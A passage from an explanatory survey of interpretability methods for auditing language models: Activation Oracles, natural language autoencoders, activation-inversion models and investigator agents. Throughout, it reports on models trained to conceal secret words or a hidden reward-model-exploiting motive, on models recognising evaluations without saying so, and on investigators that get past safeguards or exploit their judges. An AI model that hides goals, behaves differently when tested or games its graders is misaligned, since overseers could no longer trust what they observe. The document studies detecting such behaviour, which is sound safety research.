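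$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $v$ is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so $h'$ is (3, 9). A $v$ of (0, 0.2) would give the same result, because the formula uses only the direction of $v$. This lets the oracle accept inputs of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations.

Three of the tests used models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In the game of Taboo, a copy of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle had previously received activations only from the original Gemma. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Another test used copies of Llama 3.3 70B that followed encoded instructions and concealed them. The oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best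 such method. For a fourth test, the team fine-tuned models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The oracle and the best earlier method both scored 2 out of 5 at finding out what these models had learned, which meant they identified the subject of the advice but not that anything was wrong with it.

The strongest methods that didn't use the model's internals were surprisingly competitive. One simply had the model complete a user message that began with "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tests. They also needed much less preparation than the multi-step pipelines in the comparison, since a user only has to write a question.

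More varied training helped. The team compared four levels of training, from none to the full mixture, on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best in ten. Part of the gain came from the variety rather than the amount of data, since on Qwen3-8B, 400,000 examples that included nearby-text prediction generally worked better than 400,000 that didn't.

Transluce used this design in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, published on 20 August 2026. A trillion parameters is about 14 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open-weight model in the original study. Earlier results give some reason to expect larger decoders to be better. In Pan and colleagues' test with the scientists, accuracy rose from 12% for a Llama with 1 billion parameters to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion. But most of that gain came between 1 billion and 3 billion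 parameters, and the subject models grew along with the decoders. The method also needs more compute for larger subject models, because an oracle starts as a copy of its subject.

Transluce and the labs influenced each other here. Steinhardt co-wrote LatentQA, a team with several Anthropic members generalised it, and Transluce then scaled up that team's version.

### Reading the input back

A decoder can give a correct answer without learning anything about how the subject model works. If the input mentions Italy and the question asks for the country's currency, the decoder might recover the word "Italy" from the activations and answer "the euro" from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. Reading the activations then adds nothing, since the auditor already has the input and could give it to any language model.

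Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this on the questions about countries, athletes and companies that Pan and colleagues had used. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input as text, with no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

| Subject model | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
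|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. On questions about currencies, this scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the decoder. The results don't prove that the decoder works by reconstructing the input, but a decoder that did only that could still score well on these questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the decoder extracts anything more from the activations.

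A better test needs facts that the subject model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the subject model on their biographies. When the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, the LatentQA decoder got the person's country right 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts and to zero when they used made-up countries and foods, so the decoder had apparently been inferring the country from the name.

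They then reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the decoder and not to the subject. A faithful decoder should have got every question wrong, because the information wasn't in the subject. The decoder gave the made-up answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only a few possible answers, but even those guesses used made-up words that only the decoder had learned.

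Activation Oracles do somewhat better on this kind of test. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave fine-tuned subject models only the sentence "My name is" followed by an invented person's name, then asked the oracles about that person. With shuffled facts, the oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained open-weight model. Text inversion can't explain the improvement, because the input doesn't contain the facts. The subject models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of what an auditor could have learned by asking the models directly.

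*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found further problems when testing the public oracles for Qwen3 on more realistic tasks. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, their answers were confident but made up. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text, unsurprisingly, since most of an oracle's training consists of predicting such text.

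They had also found that the oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but this result probably understates what the oracles can detect. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question is. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time. But when the researchers used the probability it gave to "Yes" as a score, a randomly chosen sycophantic case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case 83% of the time.

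### Blind spots

It seems natural to train an oracle on the very model that one wants to audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. They then asked the oracles to name the words. These are the results for models that gave hints and had trained only on the game:

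| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became bad at reporting "leaf" but remained fairly good at reporting "moon". A simple classifier could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. It failed later, when it turned those activations into an answer. For models that refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

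The oracle probably learns to ignore a concept that is present in every training example because such a concept doesn't help tell one example from another. If so, the problem could extend well beyond a word game to audits for traits that affect everything a model does, such as a hidden goal, since those traits would also be present throughout the oracle's training data. In this experiment, the researchers could avoid the problem by using an oracle trained on the model before it learned the secret. That is harder when a trait emerged gradually during training and nobody knows which earlier version is free of it.

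### Confidence

Even an oracle that is often wrong could be useful if it indicated which answers to trust. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warned that their oracle didn't do this, because its training had never rewarded it for expressing uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence from outside the oracle. They tested four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, on Taboo with 20 secret words. The oracles named the right word 17% to 65% of the time.

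Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for telling whether its answers were correct. For a Qwen model hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave a rating of 100 to both a correct answer and an incorrect one. On average, that oracle gave higher ratings when it was wrong.

Asking the same question repeatedly worked much better. The researchers sampled 20 answers, took the most common one and used its share of the sample as the confidence. In the "blue" example, the correct answer got 75% and the incorrect one 10%. These estimates matched the real accuracy fairly well once the researchers tuned the amount of randomness, using only five known secret words. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better. This more than doubled one oracle's accuracy, because generic words such as "secret" take probability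 away from the real answer in free text.

Neither method fully solves the problem. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour doesn't have a list of candidates. Agreement between samples shows only that an oracle is consistent, and one that can't recognise "leaf" might give the same wrong word 20 times. The choice of layer can also matter more than any confidence method. In one Qwen model, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

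### Repairs

Bauer and colleagues, who included Karvonen, tried to fix the training. They blamed much of the vagueness on the LatentQA questions, which often asked for details of a prompt that the activations might not contain. When those details are missing, an oracle can only guess, so training on such questions rewards guessing. In their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the subject model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but answerable from its activations if the subject model has already begun working towards the second.

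They also trained the oracle to predict text written by the subject model instead of text from web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted activation. With all the changes, the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 on AObench, the team's own set of tests, where guessing scores zero. The new questions made the largest difference and alone raised the score to 0.310.

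The oracles also became easier to use. The score for concrete, specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where guessing again scores zero. The score for avoiding invented details fell at first, probably because more specific answers contain more claims that can be false. It then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the team added the other changes. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal and the gains in usability substantial, and they say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

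Filtering helps when the auditor can accept missing things. On Taboo, answers based on a single token's activation were right 46.6% of the time. When the team sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor would get 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, and no answer for the other 806. That could suit someone looking for leads to investigate, but not someone who has to certify that a model contains nothing hidden.

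The repaired oracles have a fairly narrow range of uses. For simple yes-or-no properties, a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations, is still hard to beat, and extra training on such tasks never made the oracles outperform it. When a model writes out its reasoning, reading the text often gives the same insight as an oracle. Bauer and colleagues think the oracles are best for open-ended questions, such as why a model suddenly abandons a line of reasoning. On that task, even the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the last 50 tokens' activations, compared with 1.26 with only the last token's. The higher score beat asking Qwen3-8B the same question with the full text. Bauer and colleagues expect decoders that learn by reconstructing activations, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, to be a better starting point for training.

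The most useful application would be detecting thoughts that a model doesn't write down. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked after a conversation, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so reading its reasoning would miss most of this awareness.

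In November, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a test for this case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then gave an Activation Oracle the model's activations from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The oracle did not consistently beat chance, and neither did ten linear probes or 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words. The problem therefore isn't specific to oracles.

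The sign is an imperfect label, which may explain part of the failure. The model used it on nearly every question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. It may have learned to associate the sign partly with exam-style questions. But format can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

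## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and the outside methods

Activation Oracles learn from indirect tasks because nobody has correct descriptions of activations to train them on. Anthropic published a way round this problem on 7 May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have carried much of the original's information. The two models together are a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

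### From activation to text and back

The model that writes the description, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the subject model. It receives the activation $h$ in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$ and outputs an estimate of $h$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

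$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{verbalizer}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers scale every activation to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

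If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the open-weight versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

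A fresh copy of the subject model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would need to track at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the last token's activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

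The loss does not require the description to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. A penalty for moving too far from the starting style helps prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

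### Audits of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five conversations they examined, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

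The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the fine-tuning data. This is the paper's most convincing case study because the evidence for the hypothesis didn't come from an NLA.

Editing a description can test whether its content affects the model. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activations. Opus then used the new rhyme, "mouse" or "house", about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

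NLAs also provided evidence that Claude recognises tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 16% of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

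Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect that belief and checked how their measure of it responded. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness of being tested or left it the same. Steering the model's activations towards or away from this awareness moved the measure in the expected direction.

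Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation encoding benchmark formatting or an artificial prompt would respond to these changes in the same way. I think they are right that the experiments don't establish a belief. The measure can still be useful for comparing tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but it can miss obvious cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the NLA indicated awareness less often than Claude mentioned being tested, partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

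### The auditing game

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

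Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes stated that idea explicitly, although the NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents.

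The comparison is encouraging, but an auditor with an NLA still failed about six times in seven. The researchers also had help that a real auditor might lack, because they trained the NLA at a layer where an earlier Anthropic study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave no further benefit. When they could search the full training data, they tended to search the wrong part, and the NLA helped.

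### False claims

NLAs often confabulate. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore read NLA output for repeated themes and check important findings with other methods.

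The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the errors. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge individual claims. Deleting a false claim also did more damage when the claim was related to the text, since a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still contains the information that the text is about Korean history.

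Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for four open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested all four. One judge model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description. Another compared the description's claims with the source:

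| Subject model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column may overstate the problem, since a true claim about the model's own computation would count as unsupported if the text didn't contain it. Still, a description can clearly be informative even when most of its details are wrong. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs with the same recipe, false claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. They reduced the increase by having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess.

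*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the reconstructor of one released NLA could judge descriptions of activations. It ranked an activation's own description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the other description differed only in a single false claim, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 comparisons, that result is also consistent with guessing. The test assumed that the NLA's original description was true, which is doubtful given Lek and colleagues' figures. If some of the original claims were also false, those comparisons had no right answer.

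Anthropic has since tried to reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training on Qwen3-8B in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are hard to prove false.

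Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for revealing how the model solved a maths problem and for identifying when a book was written. The NLA may have replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more. NLAs were also among the tools that didn't help Claude in Karvonen and colleagues' study of edited prompts.

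However, descriptions sometimes reveal information that a model can't report. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at this from the essay alone, so the advantage may shrink as models improve.

### What Anthropic took from outside

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite LatentQA, Activation Oracles and two Transluce projects (the decoders for beliefs about users and Predictive Concept Decoders). They object that researchers can train such decoders only where they have some way of knowing what the activations encode, so the training data is narrow and the decoder has to generalise far beyond it. This is a fair description of LatentQA, but it fits Predictive Concept Decoders less well, because their encoder learns from ordinary web text before anyone writes a question.

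The paper also credits Predictive Concept Decoders with grounding their answers in a short list of concepts. NLAs have no equivalent, so a user can't tell which part of an activation led to a statement. The verbalizer might infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

Anthropic also used outside work directly, fine-tuning Opus 4.6 verbalizers on the LatentQA questions to turn them into question-answering decoders. These did better than a decoder with no earlier training on activations. But first training a decoder to reproduce the text before an activation, as Activation Oracles do, was simpler, often worked about as well and took less compute. For future work, the paper proposes training one model to describe activations, infer facts about users and predict the results of patching experiments. Transluce had already worked on the last two of these tasks.

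The idea of training on reconstruction has a separate origin. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method in Anthropic's fellows programme, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. Neuronpedia (2026) names Pan, Karvonen and Huang among the researchers whose work NLAs build on, and says the key difference is that NLAs use a reconstructing model and mostly unsupervised training.

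While writing their paper, Anthropic's researchers learned that Chalnev had developed nearly the same method. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) trained a decoder to describe Qwen3-8B's activations in text and a reconstructor to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The decoder learned first from about 50,000 LatentQA and text-prediction examples, then from 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on reconstruction. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The descriptions identified the correct activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases.

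Chalnev was nevertheless doubtful about the descriptions. For a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. It never gave the right answer to arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, such as 4 × 7, although a linear probe could read the first digit from the activation every time. Linear probes also did better on every classification task. Chalnev's explanation is that the training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and guessing the original passage is an easy way to do that. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested open-weight NLAs on maths problems that the model solved without writing out its reasoning, and reached a similar conclusion: "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

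### Checking the text on the subject model

An NLA's reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so it can come to rely on false claims that happen to be informative. A method from November 2026 uses the unchanged subject model as the judge instead. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take a direction $v$ and write a passage $x$ that makes the subject's activations point the same way. The passage's score is its best match at any token:

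$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the subject's activation at token $t$. If $v$ is (1, 0) and a passage's two tokens have activations (0, 2) and (3, 4), the cosines are 0 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. The direction can come from an activation, a sparse autoencoder feature or a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. De Schamphelaere and colleagues call the trained writer a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM).

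In one example, the subject model is given a passage about a woman whose letters stopped coming after a telegram. The passage never mentions war. From the activation at the final full stop, the MAEM generated a similar passage about a man who didn't come back from the war. Anyone with the subject model can run it on the new passage and check that the activations match. This is a better check than an NLA's reconstruction because the subject model hasn't been trained to work with the MAEM. But it applies to the passage as a whole, so a reader still has to work out whether "war" is what the two activations have in common.

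The researchers compared a MAEM and an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | MAEM | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with new activations, similar total text length | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Identifying a steering vector's concept | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Identifying a steering vector's personality trait | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Naming an unstated concept in a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Naming an unstated step towards an answer | 50.0% | 81.5% |
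| Naming a topic that the prompt tells the model to focus on or mention | 40.5% | 38.1% |

The MAEM's largest win is in the first row, but that test favours it because it had trained on almost exactly this task. An NLA describes an activation and isn't meant to reproduce it. Searching 10 million tokens of ordinary text for the best match gave 0.57. The two methods were statistically tied on both kinds of steering vector and on the topic test, and the MAEM's texts for steering vectors were about a quarter as long as the NLA's. The NLA was better at naming unstated content when the researchers checked for exact words. When a judge model scored the answers, the NLA's lead remained clear only for unstated steps.

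MAEMs also fail to activate some features. In a test set, eight attempts per feature activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features, and 6.5% stayed inactive after 64. The passages for a feature also tended to resemble one another. Descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the new texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text.

De Schamphelaere trained the NLA for this comparison because Anthropic hadn't released one for Qwen3.6-27B. According to its model card, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, its FVE had risen from 53% to about 75% by the training step used in the comparison. That is within the range Anthropic reported for Claude, but FVE isn't comparable between subject models, so it doesn't establish that this NLA is as good as Anthropic's.

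Celeste De Schamphelaere was at MATS, which supplied funding and computing power. Two other authors were advisers from Anthropic, and one of them, Euan Ong, is also a lead author of the NLA paper. The remaining authors were at Arb Research. The MAEM is therefore outside work done with close help from Anthropic. Neither Transluce nor EleutherAI was involved, but the paper suggests activation inversion as early training for other decoders, within the research programme that Steinhardt set out in 2025.

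### Method and access

Training on reconstruction is a difference in method that anyone with open weights and enough computing power can adopt. Chalnev did so independently, and Lek and colleagues' three NLAs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.75. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took Anthropic a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. An NLA also generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of even one conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

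The main advantage of an NLA over an Activation Oracle is that an auditor doesn't have to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian. A decoder that is guessing can also pick up its answer from the question. But an auditor with a specific question may prefer an Activation Oracle, because an NLA's description might not mention the subject.

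Anthropic's most convincing result, tracing the language switching, required activations from unreleased versions of Opus 4.6 and then the fine-tuning data to test the hypothesis. The evaluation-awareness figures also required Claude's activations, and real user conversations for comparison. No outside group could have produced either result without Anthropic's cooperation, however good its decoder was.

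The auditing game depends less on access, because some of the successful agents never had the training data. Outsiders can build similar tests by training open-weight models to hide something. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this on a small scale, using NLAs to describe how the activations of Taboo models, which hide a secret word, differed from those of the original models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the Taboo models. On the harder problem of detecting broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning, the NLAs did better than a method that didn't use activations but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

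## Investigator agents that search for unwanted behaviour

An investigator agent is a language model that researchers train or prompt to find inputs that bring out a specified behaviour in a subject model. Circuit tracing and activation decoders both need an input to start from, so they can't be used to study misbehaviour that occurs only on prompts nobody has tried yet. Investigator agents search for those prompts.

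### Why fixed tests miss rare behaviour

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of prompts before releasing it. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice once in every million requests. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching this, but a service that handles a billion requests will give the advice about 1,000 times. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this difference in scale as a major difficulty in developing evaluations.

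In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size, so a developer can estimate the risk over far more queries than it has tested. But a forecast that one query in the next hundred million will produce the behaviour doesn't identify the query, and the developer needs an example to work out what went wrong.

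### Learning to write the prompt

Transluce released its first investigators on the day it launched in October 2024. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at Stanford, describes the method in full. In the simpler version of the task, the investigator receives an exact response and must write a prompt that makes the subject model produce it. In the other version, it receives a rubric, which consists of a question about the response and the answer that the response should support.

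For exact responses, the training objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

Here $y$ is the target response, $x$ the prompt, $p_m$ the subject model and $p_\theta$ the investigator. The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely, the second rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts to which the subject model assigns low probability. Without this penalty, a search can end up with gibberish that happens to elicit the response.

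When both weights equal 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule and produces each prompt with probability proportional to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. Li and colleagues use the target "over the lazy dog" as an example. Suppose that "The quick brown fox jumps" has a one-in-a-billion probability as text and leads to the target 90% of the time, while "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" might have a one-in-a-trillion probability and work 95% of the time. A search based only on success rate would choose the second prompt, but under Bayes' rule the first is about 950 times as likely. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) extends this kind of inference to other questions about models.

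Finding a prompt that produces a given response is much harder than generating a response from a prompt. Li and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 8B continue a million passages of web text, then trained the investigator, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each original passage from its continuation. After this supervised stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right subject, but they didn't reliably produce the target response.

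The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other. The investigator wrote five prompts for each target, and the researchers computed how likely each prompt made the target. Training then made the investigator more likely to write the better prompt in each pair.

DPO worked, but often by an uninteresting route. Given an encyclopaedia passage about red pandas, the investigator wrote a prompt that already contained most of the passage, relying on the model's tendency to repeat itself. Someone auditing the model would learn little from that. In the last stage, which Li and colleagues base on an optimisation method called Frank-Wolfe, the investigator goes through several more rounds of DPO with a penalty for prompts that its earlier versions would have written:

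$$r(x,y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the earlier investigators assign a log-probability of −5 to a familiar prompt and −40 to an unfamiliar one. The familiar prompt gets a bonus of 2.5 and the unfamiliar one a bonus of 20, so the unfamiliar prompt can score higher even if it makes the target much less likely. In the red panda example, the investigators in later rounds wrote a fact sheet about the animal and the opening of a news story about research on it.

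Li and colleagues tested each stage on 4,096 passages. The scores below are log-probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average score | Score of best attempt | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All Frank-Wolfe rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The combined investigator does worse than DPO on average, but its best attempt is better than DPO's. The best attempt matters more to an auditor who can try many prompts.

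The rubric version needs an extra step because it starts without a target response. One model learns to write responses that satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then looks for prompts that lead to those responses. Training the investigator on the judge's score without the intermediate response did no better than supervised training alone.

Li and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 3,600 rubrics for false beliefs drawn from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 3,804 rubrics for behaviours described in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the false beliefs and 80.7% of the psychiatric behaviours. They also tested whether the investigators could get past models' safeguards. The investigators succeeded almost every time with Llama 3.1 8B and much less often with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

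The two rubric results are less impressive than they look. A rubric counted as a success if any of 25 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85%. Supervised training alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the more elaborate stages added only a few percentage points.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the prompt was a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten. Llama's reply, about an enzyme in the vampire's saliva, could just be a continuation of the story. Llama did make a real error on the belief that matadors use red capes because red angers bulls. The investigator asked a normal question about the visual cues that matadors use, and Llama answered that the cape's colour stimulates the bull.

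Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also judged responses during training, and Li and colleagues saw some investigators exploit their judges. Eliciting exact strings avoids this problem, because success is a probability that anyone with the subject model can compute. This makes it a good task for studying scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to quantities such as model size or computing power. On 19 August 2026, Transluce returned to the task in *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation*. The earlier paper had included a small comparison of investigators with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On one set of strings, the smaller investigator succeeded 100% of the time and the larger one 99%, though the smaller one needed ten rounds of training instead of four. On another set, the smaller one succeeded 84% of the time and the larger one 100%.

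### The propensity bound

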